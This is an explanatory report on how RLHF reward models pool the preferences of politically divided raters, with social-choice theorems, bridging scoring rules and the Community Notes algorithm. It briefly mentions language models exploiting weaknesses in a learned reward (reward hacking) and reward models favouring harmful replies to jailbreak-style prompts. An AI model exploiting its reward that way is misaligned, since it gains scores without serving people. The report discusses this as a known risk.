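# Using the combined preferences of politically divided people to train and test language models

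## How human ratings shape a language model, and what changes when the raters disagree

Companies that build large language models, which are programs that generate text, rely on human judgment both to adjust a model's behaviour and to check the result. A rater is a person who judges a model's answers for either purpose. People want much the same thing from an answer to many requests, but they often disagree when the subject is abortion, immigration or taxation. A model trained on their judgments will still produce some answer on these subjects. One proposal is to favour answers that people on both sides of an issue approve of. The social network X already applies a similar rule in Community Notes, its programme for attaching user-written context to posts.

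### From comparisons to a trained model

A language model is first trained to predict the next piece of text in a document, which is a different skill from answering a question well. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common method for improving its answers. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

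The modern form of this method comes from work on simulated robots and Atari games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a robot or game and asked which clip looked better. About an hour of these judgments was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a movement whose success is hard to define with a formula. Training takes hundreds or thousands of hours of simulated activity, far too much for people to watch, so the researchers trained a predictor on a small number of human choices and used it to score the rest. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the program did.

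OpenAI extended the method to general-purpose language models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company turned GPT-3 into a model called InstructGPT in three steps, with the help of 40 contractors who had passed a screening test.

1. The contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts.
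2. The model produced several answers to the same prompt, and the contractors ranked them. From rankings on about 33,000 prompts the team trained a reward model, which takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The reward model's job is to give the higher number to the answer the contractors would prefer.
3. The language model answered about 31,000 prompts with no human looking on. The reward model scored each answer, and a standard algorithm adjusted the language model so that high-scoring answers became more likely.

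A developer can then repeat the second and third steps with fresh comparisons. The contractors preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which had over a hundred times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

Two features of this procedure matter for politics. In the third step, the language model is trained on predictions of what the raters would like, not directly on their ratings. The raters' choices are also relative. Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the preferred answer need not be good, only better than the alternatives on the screen. A rater who sees two slanted answers on gun control and picks the less irritating one hasn't told the developer what answer he would have liked to read.

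### One scale for everyone

To turn choices into numbers, the reward model needs a rule that connects the two. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Give answer $i$ a reward $r_i$ and answer $j$ a reward $r_j$. The probability that a rater prefers $i$ to $j$ is then

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}$$

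The predicted probability that a rater prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. It is 50% when the rewards are equal, about 73% when the first response's reward is higher by 1, and about 88% when it is higher by 2. Adding 100 to every reward doesn't change these probabilities, so a single reward has no meaning by itself. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the odds of one beating the other.

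Training infers rewards from the raters' choices. For each pair of answers a rater has judged, the reward model assigns a probability to the rater's choice, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. A probability of 73% gives a penalty of 0.31, and 27% gives 1.31. Adjusting the model to reduce the total penalty over thousands of pairs raises the rewards for the kinds of answer that raters tend to choose.

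The formula includes a reward for each answer but nothing about the rater. It assumes that each answer has one true quality, which all raters perceive imperfectly. If two raters choose differently, it can explain this only as chance deciding between answers of similar quality. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that a person responds at random, because people make mistakes at a constant rate even when one option is far better. This addition still treats disagreement as noise around a common standard.

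For a backflip, that is probably harmless, but it goes wrong when raters consistently disagree. Suppose there are two groups of ten raters, and each rater compares the same two answers ten times. In the first group, every rater tosses a coin. In the second, five raters always choose the first answer and five always choose the second. Each group produces about fifty votes for each answer, so without the raters' names, the two datasets look alike. The best-fitting difference in reward is about zero for both. Yet the raters in the first group have no preference, while everyone in the second group does, and half of them will be disappointed whichever answer they get.

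### Errors and values

As the two groups show, people may disagree because somebody has made a mistake or because they want different things. The rest of the subject depends on this distinction.

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, separate the two with a pair of questions: whether climate change is occurring, and whether one favours carbon taxes. Suppose a rater marks down an answer because he believes that the planet has not warmed. He is wrong, and with better information he would choose differently. A developer can reasonably treat his vote as an error, and if other raters' errors are independent of his, collecting more votes will wash them out. (If many raters share the same misconception, more votes will only entrench it.)

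Two raters can accept the same estimates of how far a carbon tax would raise fuel prices and cut emissions, yet disagree about an answer that favours the tax. One gives more weight to people who have to drive to work and can't easily pay more, and the other to people who will live with the warming. Rating more carefully won't make them agree. The average of their ratings also isn't an estimate of a fact that both were trying to report, unlike the average of several thermometer readings.

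Real disputes mix disagreements about values and facts. People who argue about a carbon tax also argue about how much it would cut emissions, which is a factual question, though a hard one. Repeated ratings help a little in sorting this out. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) had people in Britain rate every statement twice, and dropped the ratings of those whose two verdicts didn't match well enough. This filters out noise from raters who contradict themselves within the hour. When two raters contradict each other but each stick to their own verdict, their disagreement is stable, though this check can't tell whether it comes from different values or a false belief.

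Bakker and colleagues objected that existing training methods treated preferences as "homogeneous and static". They thought this was reasonable for summarising an article, because the text determines what a summary should contain, but unreasonable for political questions. Ouyang and colleagues also acknowledged that the procedure used to train InstructGPT fits a model to the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and researchers, and not to human values more broadly. They found that contractors who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had. This is decent evidence that the model had learned more than the quirks of a few individuals, but we can infer little from it about divisive questions. Ouyang and colleagues list requests on which people disagree among the matters that need more study.

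Who the raters are hardly matters if they are careful and differ only by error, but it matters a good deal if they differ in values. Developers commonly use pooling, which combines all ratings into one score regardless of which side they came from, so the make-up of the group helps decide which answer wins. Outsiders usually can't inspect that group. Lambert notes that professional workforces produce the data for the most popular models, and that as of 2026 no open model had come with fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. Lambert also notes that developers use ratings generated by other AI systems, in proportions nobody has published.

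### Training targets and evaluation targets

A training target is the quantity that a developer adjusts a model to increase. An evaluation target is the quantity someone uses to judge the finished model. If the two are the same, a model can score well without having the quality the score is meant to measure, just as students drilled for an exam can pass without understanding the subject.

Any measure built on ratings is a proxy, and its flaws matter far more in training than in testing. Raters tend to favour long answers and answers that flatter their beliefs, and Lambert lists both among the biases that pass from ratings into models. A preference for length distorts test scores somewhat, but in training it rewards the model for every added paragraph, over many thousands of rounds, until its answers are long in ways that don't help the reader. Christiano and colleagues warned in 2017 that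 a hand-written reward often produces behaviour that scores well without satisfying people's actual preferences. A learned reward also has weaknesses that a model can exploit, which is one reason they kept collecting new human comparisons during training.

Raters also need to make new comparisons because the language model changes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, makes this point about reward models in general. It describes the Bradley–Terry model as a local approximation and notes that a language model trained against a reward model can alter the comparisons that raters will face later. A reward model that predicted raters' choices well among last month's answers may predict them badly among this month's.

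Evaluation and training targets also differ in how many answers need scores. In a test, people can rate a fixed set of answers. Stray and colleagues did this with 1,600 answers and 7,434 participants, using approval from both sides of an issue as the evaluation target. Training requires a score for every answer the model tries out, so in practice the training target is a prediction of approval, including the predictor's mistakes. Those mistakes can make a measure risky for training even when it is sound for testing.

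A reward model's raw scores work well enough in training, where only the differences between answers matter, but they are a poor way to judge a finished model because the scale has no zero point and no fixed unit. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends judging a reward model by how well it predicts choices outside its training data and by the behaviour it leads to, and advises against reading its scores as absolute amounts of value.

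### A hundred raters and four answers

The later arguments use an invented example in which a developer recruits 100 raters and asks them about a carbon tax. The 60 who favour it form side L, and the 40 who oppose it form side R.

In this report, a side means the people who take the same position on one disputed issue, and it need not match a political party. Stray and colleagues asked their American participants for a position on each issue separately, and found that opinions on labour unions and the death penalty were only weakly related to the general divide between liberals and conservatives. Someone on side L of the carbon tax issue may agree with most of side R on another issue.

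A user asks the model whether the country should adopt the tax, and the model has four candidate answers:

- Answer A argues for the tax, as side L would.
- Answer B argues against it, as side R would.
- Answer C states the case of each side and endorses neither. This is a balanced answer.
- Answer D declines to discuss the matter.

The raters will judge all four. The 60 to 40 split describes the people this developer recruited, and it may differ from the split among the model's users or in the country.

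### The idea of bridging

Bridging means increasing mutual understanding and trust between divided people, so that they can argue, deliberate or cooperate productively. A bridging rule is a scoring rule that serves this aim by favouring items approved by people who usually disagree.

Ovadya and Thorburn (2023), in *Bridging Systems*, trace the word "bridging" to research on social capital, where it describes ties between people who differ, and to the work of facilitators who bring opponents together. Aviv Ovadya, a researcher on technology and society, did the most to bring the word into use for algorithms. He proposed "bridging-based ranking" in February 2022 in a post for the Belfer Center, *Can Algorithmic Recommendation Systems Be Good For Democracy?* Within two weeks, Austin Clyde criticized the idea in *Algorithmic Systems Designed to Reduce Polarization Could Hurt Democracy, Not Help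 It* (2022), which credits Ovadya with the term.

Ovadya was writing about social media feeds. Most large platforms rank posts by how likely a person is to click, comment or linger, which he argued rewards divisiveness. He gave the example of two articles about immigration, one likely to deepen division and one likely to help each side understand the other. An engagement-based feed will tend to promote the first because it keeps people ranting and scrolling, while a bridging feed would promote the second. In a longer report that followed in May, *Bridging-Based Ranking* (2022), he cited early examples, including Birdwatch, the Twitter experiment that became Community Notes, and Polis, a consultation tool used in Taiwan that surfaces statements with support across groups.

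A feed that uses a bridging rule selects among posts people have already written, whereas a language model trained on one would write its text to win approval from both sides. Ovadya and Thorburn concede that nobody can compute mutual understanding directly, so a working system has to rely on proxies, and approval across a divide is one of the simplest. A model's answer on the carbon tax might earn that approval by explaining each side to the other, or by being so vague that neither side objects.

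Can approval from opposing sides work as a target for training or testing a language model? If so, whose values would the model's answers reflect, given that someone has to choose the raters, define the sides and decide how much approval from each is enough?

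## What theory shows about pooling divided preferences

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how a group turns its members' preferences into one decision. Its results apply to raters because pooling their judgments into a single reward amounts to an election. The four answers on the carbon tax show the main difficulty.

### The same opinions, different winners

Answer A makes the case for the tax, B makes the case against it, C is balanced, and D is a refusal. Suppose every rater on side L ranks them A, C, D, B, from best to worst, and every rater on side R ranks them B, C, D, A.

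If the raters vote on each pair of answers, A beats B, C and D by 60 to 40 each time. An option that wins all its head-to-head votes is called a Condorcet winner. The Borda count instead awards points by an answer's position in each rater's ranking. With four answers, first place earns 3 points, second place 2, third place 1 and last place 0.

| Answer | Points from side L (60 raters) | Points from side R (40 raters) | Total |
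|---|---|---|---|
| C, balanced | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| A, for the tax | 180 | 0 | 180 |
| B, against the tax | 0 | 120 | 120 |
| D, refusal | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The balanced answer wins the Borda count because everyone ranks it second, while 40 people rank A last. Pairwise voting does not measure how low those 40 people rank A.

The result also depends on how many raters are recruited from each side. With 70 raters from side L and 30 from side R, A beats C by 210 points to 200, although nobody has changed their mind. A overtakes C once at least 67 of the 100 raters come from side L.

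The winner also depends on which answers the developer offers. If the developer offers only A and C, A wins by 60 to 40 under either rule. A also wins if the developer removes only D, the refusal, even though every rater ranks D below C. With three answers worth 2, 1 and 0 points, A gets 120, C gets 100 and B gets 80. C's earlier win depended on every rater having a weaker answer to rank below it. So a developer can get a different winner by changing the rule, the mix of raters or the answers on offer, even when the raters' opinions stay the same.

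### Why ordinary preference learning resembles a Borda count

The usual training method is close to one of these rules, the Borda count. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's side on the carbon tax. They proved that a reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula ranks answers by Borda count, which they define as the average probability that a rater prefers an answer to the alternatives. In the example, C wins 40% of its comparisons with A, 60% of those with B and all of those with D, for an average of 67%. A wins 60% against each of the others, for an average of 60%.

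This happens because, at the best fit, the formula predicts the correct total number of wins for each answer across all its comparisons, but can get individual match-ups wrong. In the example, the fitted rewards are about 0.54 for C, 0.32 for A, −0.32 for B and −0.54 for D. These rewards imply that 55% of raters prefer C to A, when in fact 60% prefer A.

The proof assumes that there are unlimited comparisons, that every pair of answers comes up equally often, and that the reward model can give any answer any reward. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly. The proof also uses a small penalty on large rewards to guarantee a single best fit. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey that treats RLHF as a form of implicit voting, relays Dai and Fleisig's point that an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can produce an enormous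 range of related texts and changes while the data come in. The Borda result is best read as describing what the method tends to do when raters are divided.

In the example, that tendency leads pooling to favour the balanced answer, as a bridging rule would, but only while side L has fewer than 67 of the 100 raters and the refusal stays on the list. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an invented case where the tendency does harm. A company trains a college admissions chatbot on the preferences of its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. The high-income customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. This benefits most users slightly but deprives a minority of information they badly need.

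The method misses this because a comparison records which answer a person chose and hardly anything about how much it mattered. The same researchers proved that no deterministic method can always use such choices to rank answers correctly by average benefit, even with unlimited data. They also found that ordinary preference learning does recover the correct ranking if people's departures from the average are random and follow the same pattern for every answer. This condition is plausible when the departures are careless mistakes, but it fails for the carbon tax, where people either love or loathe A and react to C in much the same way.

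Under a Borda count, people can also gain by misreporting their preferences. Suppose 21 of the 60 raters on side L claim to prefer the refusal to the balanced answer. C's total falls from 200 to 179, and A wins with 180. Raters would need to know a good deal about the others' votes to plan this precisely, but they could easily think of systematically marking down the compromise.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also looked for hidden context in real data. They used a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which some raters had chosen the more helpful of two answers and others the less harmful. They tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful reply. A reward model trained on both kinds of judgment scored the harmful reply above the safe one on 25% of these prompts, compared with under 4% for a model trained only on the harmlessness judgments. They then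 trained a model to predict a spread of scores for each answer and judged the answer by the low end of that spread. This cut the figure to 13% and lowered the model's accuracy on helpfulness by only two percentage points. This method is somewhat like maximin, which judges an answer by its approval on the side that likes it least.

### When everyone's preference loses

A Borda count at least respects unanimity, meaning that if every rater prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer scores higher. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) showed that a reward model can lose even this property when it cannot set each answer's reward independently. It has to score answers nobody has rated, so it works from features of the text. In the paper's simplified version, the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features, and each rater's preferences also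 follow from a weighted sum of those features.

They tested the method against two requirements from social choice theory.

- **Pareto optimality:** if every rater prefers one answer to another, the reward model must rank it higher.
- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if there is a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair of answers, and some set of weights can produce it, the reward model must adopt that ranking.

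Bradley–Terry training fails both, and so does training with other common penalties. The theorem covers any training penalty that is strictly convex, or convex and never decreasing, as long as giving two answers equal rewards doesn't already minimize the penalty.

The carbon tax debate can illustrate their counterexample. Suppose answers differ in how strongly they argue for the tax (advocacy) and how well they cite evidence. A majority of raters values both qualities equally, and the rest care only about having as little advocacy as possible. The raters first compare a strong answer (advocacy 2, evidence 1), a milder one (advocacy 1, evidence 1) and a bare one (0 on both). The majority ranks them in that order and the minority in the reverse order. The best fit spaces the three rewards evenly. Advocacy alone can account for this, so evidence gets a weight of zero.

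Suppose each answer also has a near-copy. The copy of the bare answer drops a little advocacy and adds a slightly larger amount of evidence. The majority prefers this copy to the original because of the evidence, and the minority prefers it because it argues for the tax even less. The reward model still ranks the copy below the original, because its weights hardly change and are almost entirely on advocacy. The large differences that raters dispute have set those weights, and the difference they all agree on is too small to correct them.

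Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, found that a more flexible reward model does not necessarily avoid the problem. Both failures can still occur when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, and the unanimity failure can occur in small neural networks with one hidden layer. Three raters are enough to produce it. They also found that the right data can restore Pareto optimality for weighted sums, under suitable assumptions. The comparisons must evenly cover every direction in which answers can differ, and the differences must all be the same size. Even then, pairwise majority consistency can fail.

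These theorems show that violations can happen, but not how often they happen in reward models with billions of parameters, and Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical. Hollender and Kraiczy add that unanimity becomes rare as the number of raters grows, so the requirement matters most when there are few voters. They have in mind a handful of written principles, such as helpfulness and honesty, that each "vote" on an answer. A political dispute also has few voters if each side counts as one. In the carbon tax example, both sides prefer the balanced answer to the refusal, so a method that could rank the refusal higher would be hard to defend to either side.

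Pairwise majority consistency is less attractive on divided questions. In the example, the ranking that agrees with every pairwise majority is A, C, D, B, which is exactly the ranking given by side L's 60 raters. It puts the other 40 raters' last choice first. Someone who favours bridging could therefore see it as an advantage that the Borda count violates this requirement.

Ge and colleagues constructed a rule that meets both requirements. It gives first place to the answer that wins the most head-to-head votes among those that some set of weights could put first, then fills each later place in the same way. It never ranks an answer above one that everybody prefers. On the carbon tax, it would choose A. They first tried a simpler repair, which penalised the reward model only for disagreeing with majorities. This met the majority requirement, but they proved that in their setting any rule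 that uses only the majority's choice in each pair must fail Pareto optimality.

### How much satisfaction pooling can lose

The choice between A and C depends partly on how much each side would mind the other answer, which rankings don't record. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much satisfaction can be lost as a result. The paper assumes that each person gets a utility, or satisfaction, between 0 and 1 from each answer. The distortion of a training method is the worst-case ratio between the highest average utility any model could achieve and the average utility of the model the method produces. The best possible distortion is 1, and a distortion of 2 means that in the worst case people get half the average satisfaction they could have had.

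Their setting gives each person a separate Bradley–Terry formula, which replaces the difference in rewards with the difference between that person's utilities for the two answers, multiplied by a number $\beta$. The value of $\beta$ measures how reliably people choose the answer they like better. Their choices are erratic when $\beta$ is small and almost always match their preference when it is large.

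Inconsistent choices can reveal how strongly raters prefer one answer to another. Suppose that side L, with 60% of the raters, gets utility 1 from A and 0.8 from C, while side R gets 0 from A and 0.8 from C. C has the higher average utility, 0.8 against 0.6. If $\beta$, which sets how consistently raters choose the answer they prefer, is 5, side L chooses A over C only 73% of the time because its raters like the two answers almost equally. Side R chooses C 98% of the time, so C wins 55% of all comparisons. If $\beta$ is 50, each side chooses its favourite almost every time, and A wins 60% of comparisons. The data then no longer show that side L likes C almost as much as A.

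If each rater supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

when there are many possible answers, however many raters take part. The proof imagines a small minority that gets utility 1 from one special answer and nothing from the others. Everyone else gets nothing from the special answer and a tiny amount from each of the rest. With the right group sizes, every comparison comes out at 50–50, so the data can't reveal which answer is special, although it has the highest average utility. If raters supply several comparisons each, the limit still holds for the Borda count and for other rules that avoid answers which lose every head-to-head vote.

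Gölz and colleagues first considered RLHF with no limit on how far training may change the model. In this case, RLHF coincides with the Borda count, and its distortion is at most the square of the expression above. For large $\beta$, its guarantee is no better than roughly $\beta$, which is about twice the best possible.

| $\beta$ | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for RLHF without a limit on change |
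|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

In practice, developers limit how much training changes the model, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original. With such a limit, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially in $\beta$. The proof uses a case with three answers, one of which appears in nearly all the comparisons although the model can hardly ever produce it. The reward model fits the comparisons with that answer well but puts the other two, which are the only real options, in the wrong order. If the two answers in a comparison are not sampled independently but are correlated, RLHF's distortion has no upper bound.

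These are worst cases, and the exponential one requires comparison data very different from what the model writes. OpenAI's raters ranked the model's own answers, which is closer to a case that Gölz and colleagues leave open. When the comparisons come from the original model's answers, the only lower bound they know for RLHF is the milder one of roughly $\beta$.

An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible worst-case guarantee about average satisfaction, with or without the limit on change. It trains a model so that no other permitted mixture of answers would beat the model's own mixture, on average, in head-to-head comparisons. It is not a bridging rule either, because its guarantee does not protect the smaller side. In the ranking example, A beats every other answer, so Nash learning would produce A every time.

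*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the guarantee to each of several overlapping groups at once by letting the model's answer depend on the user's groups. The researchers tested the method by simulating one comparison per person from people's ratings of four coffees. For the group that fared worst, average distortion was 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. The method works only if the model has information about the user's groups and may give different people different answers, so it doesn't settle what a single default answer on the carbon tax should be.

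### How far Arrow's theorem reaches

Writers on this subject often cite a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. It concerns rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. Arrow proved that no such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It produces a consistent order, without cycles, whatever rankings people submit.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking does too.
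- The group's order of two options depends only on how individuals order those two.
- No single person's ranking always decides the outcome.

The Borda count breaks the third condition, which is why removing the refusal could change the order of A and C. Pairwise voting breaks the first condition. If three equal groups hold the rankings X > Y > Z, Y > Z > X and Z > X > Y, then majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, so the votes don't produce a consistent order.

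Arrow's conditions apply to rankings. If raters instead score every answer from 0 to 10 and the developer averages the scores, the order of answers A and C depends only on their own scores. Averaging meets the other three conditions as well. The developer has to assume that a 7 from one rater means as much as a 7 from another, and that raters don't adjust their scores to the other answers they see. Both assumptions are debatable, but they are separate from the problem Arrow found. Maximin and maximum equal approval also start from scores, so the theorem doesn't rule them out.

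RLHF falls somewhere between the two cases, since its data are choices and its output is a numerical reward. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) uses Arrow's theorem to argue for models that adapt to each user, but concedes that the theorem's formal conditions don't carry over directly. In Gârbacea's view, the lesson that still applies is that no way of combining different preferences is neutral between values. The carbon tax example supports this conclusion without the theorem, because somebody has to choose between the rule that selects A and the rule that selects C.

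### Measurements from raters and reward models

In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysian participants judged AI-written answers to 107 prompts on local and often sensitive subjects, such as the use of Malay in private companies. Each prompt had three answers, and three participants marked as many of them acceptable as they liked, which produced 321 sets of judgments. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two of the three answers had majority support, so a method that keeps a single winner would discard an answer that most of the raters accepted.

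"Most" here means two people out of three, and the participants accepted 65% of the answers they saw. If each judgment had been an independent draw with a 65% chance of approval, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more answers with majority support, which is close to what the researchers observed. The observed figure is therefore only weak evidence for Chua and colleagues' suggestion that the extra answers reflect distinct cultural viewpoints, though the participants' written reasons for accepting some of them support it a little. A stricter count is more informative. All three participants accepted more than one answer on 23 prompts, or 21%. On 41% of prompts, two or more answers tied for first place, so an arbitrary tie-break would pick the winner.

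The finding is mildly encouraging for bridging. People who would choose different favourites may still accept several of the same answers, and a forced choice between two answers hides this. But the researchers didn't group participants into opposing sides or train a reward model on the results.

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, examined whose opinions seven openly available reward models favour. The study gave each model survey questions, recorded its reward for each possible reply, and converted the rewards into percentages, as though the model were a population answering the survey. It then compared these percentages with the replies of 60 groups of Americans to questions from the Pew Research Center.

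Reward models' overall match with people's views depended mostly on the model. The order of groups from best to worst matched was more stable, with an average rank correlation between models of 0.67 (1 would mean identical orders), and 0.83 for groups defined by political party. The models best matched the views of Southerners and people with less formal education, and did worse with people at the ideological extremes. Describing a group in the prompt did little to bring the rewards closer to that group's views.

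Converting rewards into percentages calls for caution because a reward has no fixed unit. A model whose rewards differ only slightly will seem to spread its opinion evenly across the replies, and an even spread is closer to the views of a divided group than to those of a nearly unanimous one. This could partly explain the poor match with people at the extremes. Elle collected most of the data in the third quarter of 2024, so the models are now old. Three of the seven come from one project, OpenAssistant, so some agreement between them is unsurprising. Still, the seven come from five makers and favoured much the same groups, which hints that the quirks of a single rater pool aren't the only influence on whose opinions they reward.

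## Scoring rules that reward approval from opposing sides

Unlike pooling, a bridging rule keeps track of which side each rater is on and scores an answer by how well each side received it. The basic quantity is the approval score, which is the average approval of an answer among the people on one side, from 0 to 1. Suppose the raters in the carbon tax example give the four answers these scores:

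| Answer | Side L | Side R | Pooled mean, 60 L and 40 R | Pooled mean, equal numbers | Lower score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, for the tax | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| B, against the tax | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| C, balanced | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| D, refusal | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.16 |

With 60 raters from side L and 40 from side R, A's pooled mean is 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.62, which is higher than C's 0.60. With equal numbers from each side, A's mean falls to 0.55 and C scores higher. A scores higher than C when side L supplies at least 58 of the 100 raters.

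Maximin ranks each option by the lower of its two scores, and the product rule ranks it by the two scores multiplied together. Both choose C whatever the mix of raters, because the size of a side doesn't affect its average. An equally weighted mean of the two sides' scores can still favor an option with low approval from one side. If side L's approval of A rose to 1.00 and side R's to 0.25, A's mean would be 0.625, enough to beat C, but maximin and the product rule would still choose C.

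Maximin ranks the refusal (D) second, above both one-sided answers, while the product ranks it last. This difference hardly matters when a developer only wants the best of the four answers, but it could matter in training, where the reward has to rank poor answers too. If a model mostly writes one-sided answers, refusing instead would raise its maximin score and slightly lower its product score.

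*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2025) applies both rules to consensus statements, which are written to win agreement from people who disagree. Blair and Larson represent each person by a language model that imitates that person's views, and measure approval by how likely the model is to write the statement. To produce one statement, they use maximin, searching possible continuations for the text with the highest approval from the least satisfied person. To produce a lottery over several statements, they maximise the product. On the carbon tax, a coin toss between A and B gives each side an expected approval of 0.55, so C is still better. If C scored only 0.50 with each side, the coin toss would win under both rules, although every user would then get a one-sided answer.

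### How Community Notes scores a note

The calculations above assume that the developer knows each rater's side. Community Notes works without that knowledge. Contributors rate a note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0), and the program infers their viewpoints from the pattern of ratings. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the method, which predicts the rating that rater $u$ gives to note $n$ as

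$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u \cdot f_n$$

- $\mu$ is the general tendency of all raters to call notes helpful.
- $i_u$ is the rater's intercept, or leniency. It is high for someone who calls nearly everything helpful.
- $f_u$ and $f_n$ are the viewpoints of the rater and the note, each a single number. Their product is positive when the two have the same sign, which raises the predicted rating, and negative when the signs differ.
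- $i_n$ is the note's intercept. It represents whatever helpfulness is left after the other terms have explained as much as they can, and it serves as the note's score.

The program infers the viewpoints from the ratings, without any description of what they mean. It starts with a large, mostly empty table of ratings and looks for the numbers that best reproduce the ratings in it, a technique called matrix factorization. If some raters consistently like the notes that others dislike, the program can fit this pattern by giving the two groups viewpoints of opposite sign. Which group gets the positive sign is arbitrary, because reversing every sign leaves all the products unchanged.

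Let $e_{un}$ be the gap between an actual rating and the predicted one. The best numbers are those that minimise

$$\sum e_{un}^2 + 0.15\,(\mu^2 + i_n^2 + i_u^2) + 0.03\,(f_n^2 + f_u^2)$$

The squared gaps measure prediction error, and the other terms penalize large values to keep the program from overfitting a sparse table. Wojcik and colleagues chose the weights 0.15 and 0.03, so the penalty on an intercept is five times that on a viewpoint of the same size. When either could explain a note's popularity, the fit therefore favors the viewpoint. A note gets a high intercept only if people with different viewpoints rate it well, because no single value of $f_n$ can raise the predicted rating on both sides.

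### Two notes fitted by hand

In a small example of this effect, every rater has average leniency ($i_u = 0$), raters on side L have viewpoint +1, and raters on side R have viewpoint −1. The example uses $\mu = 0.17$, the value that Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* from running the program on the full public data. The real program estimates the raters' and note's values together, but fixing the raters' values allows the note's to be calculated by hand.

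Two notes each receive ten ratings, eight from side L and two from side R.

- Everyone on side L rates the partisan note helpful and everyone on side R rates it not helpful. Its average rating is 0.80.
- On each side, half the raters call the shared note helpful and half call it somewhat helpful. Its average rating is 0.75.

Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, give the formulas for the best value of each note parameter when the other is fixed. Solving them together for the partisan note means solving

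$$10.15\, i_n + 6 f_n = 6.30, \qquad 6\, i_n + 10.03 f_n = 6.98$$

The 10.15 is the number of ratings plus the penalty of 0.15, and the 6 is the sum of the raters' viewpoints (8 − 2). On the right-hand sides, 6.30 is the sum of the ratings after subtracting 0.17 from each, and 6.98 is the same sum with side R's signs reversed. Solving gives $i_n = 0.32$ and $f_n = 0.50$. For the shared note, the right-hand sides are 5.80 and 3.48, which gives $i_n = 0.57$ and $f_n = 0.01$.

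Wojcik and colleagues label a note helpful if its intercept is at least 0.40 and not helpful if it is at most −0.08. Anything in between needs more ratings. The shared note passes and the partisan note doesn't, although the partisan note has the higher average rating. (This calculation counts each penalty once per note, as Goyal and colleagues do. Counting it once per rating, another reading of the published formula, gives 0.28 and 0.47 and the same verdicts.)

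The unequal penalties matter most when one side supplies all the ratings. Suppose ten people on side L rate a note helpful and nobody on side R sees it. The ratings alone can't show whether the note is good or merely partisan, since $i_n$ and $f_n$ raise the predictions equally. The penalties split the credit one to five, giving $i_n = 0.14$ and $f_n = 0.69$. If the intercept $i_n$ had the same light penalty as the viewpoint $f_n$, it would be 0.41, and the program would publish the note even though only one side had rated it.

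The program also screens raters. In the version that Wojcik and colleagues describe, a rater must have rated at least ten notes, and a note needs at least five ratings. The program fits the model once to give each note a provisional label, drops raters whose early ratings match those labels less than 66% of the time, along with people who have written too many poor notes, and then fits the model again. The screening removed about half of the raters and half of the ratings. According to Truong and colleagues, who worked with the 2025 version, a note passes the basic publication test if its intercept is above 0.4 and its viewpoint is between −0.5 and 0.5, so a note with a strong enough slant fails however high its intercept.

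The intercept could also be used to train a language model that writes notes. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, propose training a reward model to predict how various types of user would rate a note, then computing the intercept from those predicted ratings and using it as the reward. They warn that maximising this reward alone would lead to a bland, inoffensive style, and suggest rewarding novelty as well.

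### Multiplying approval across groups

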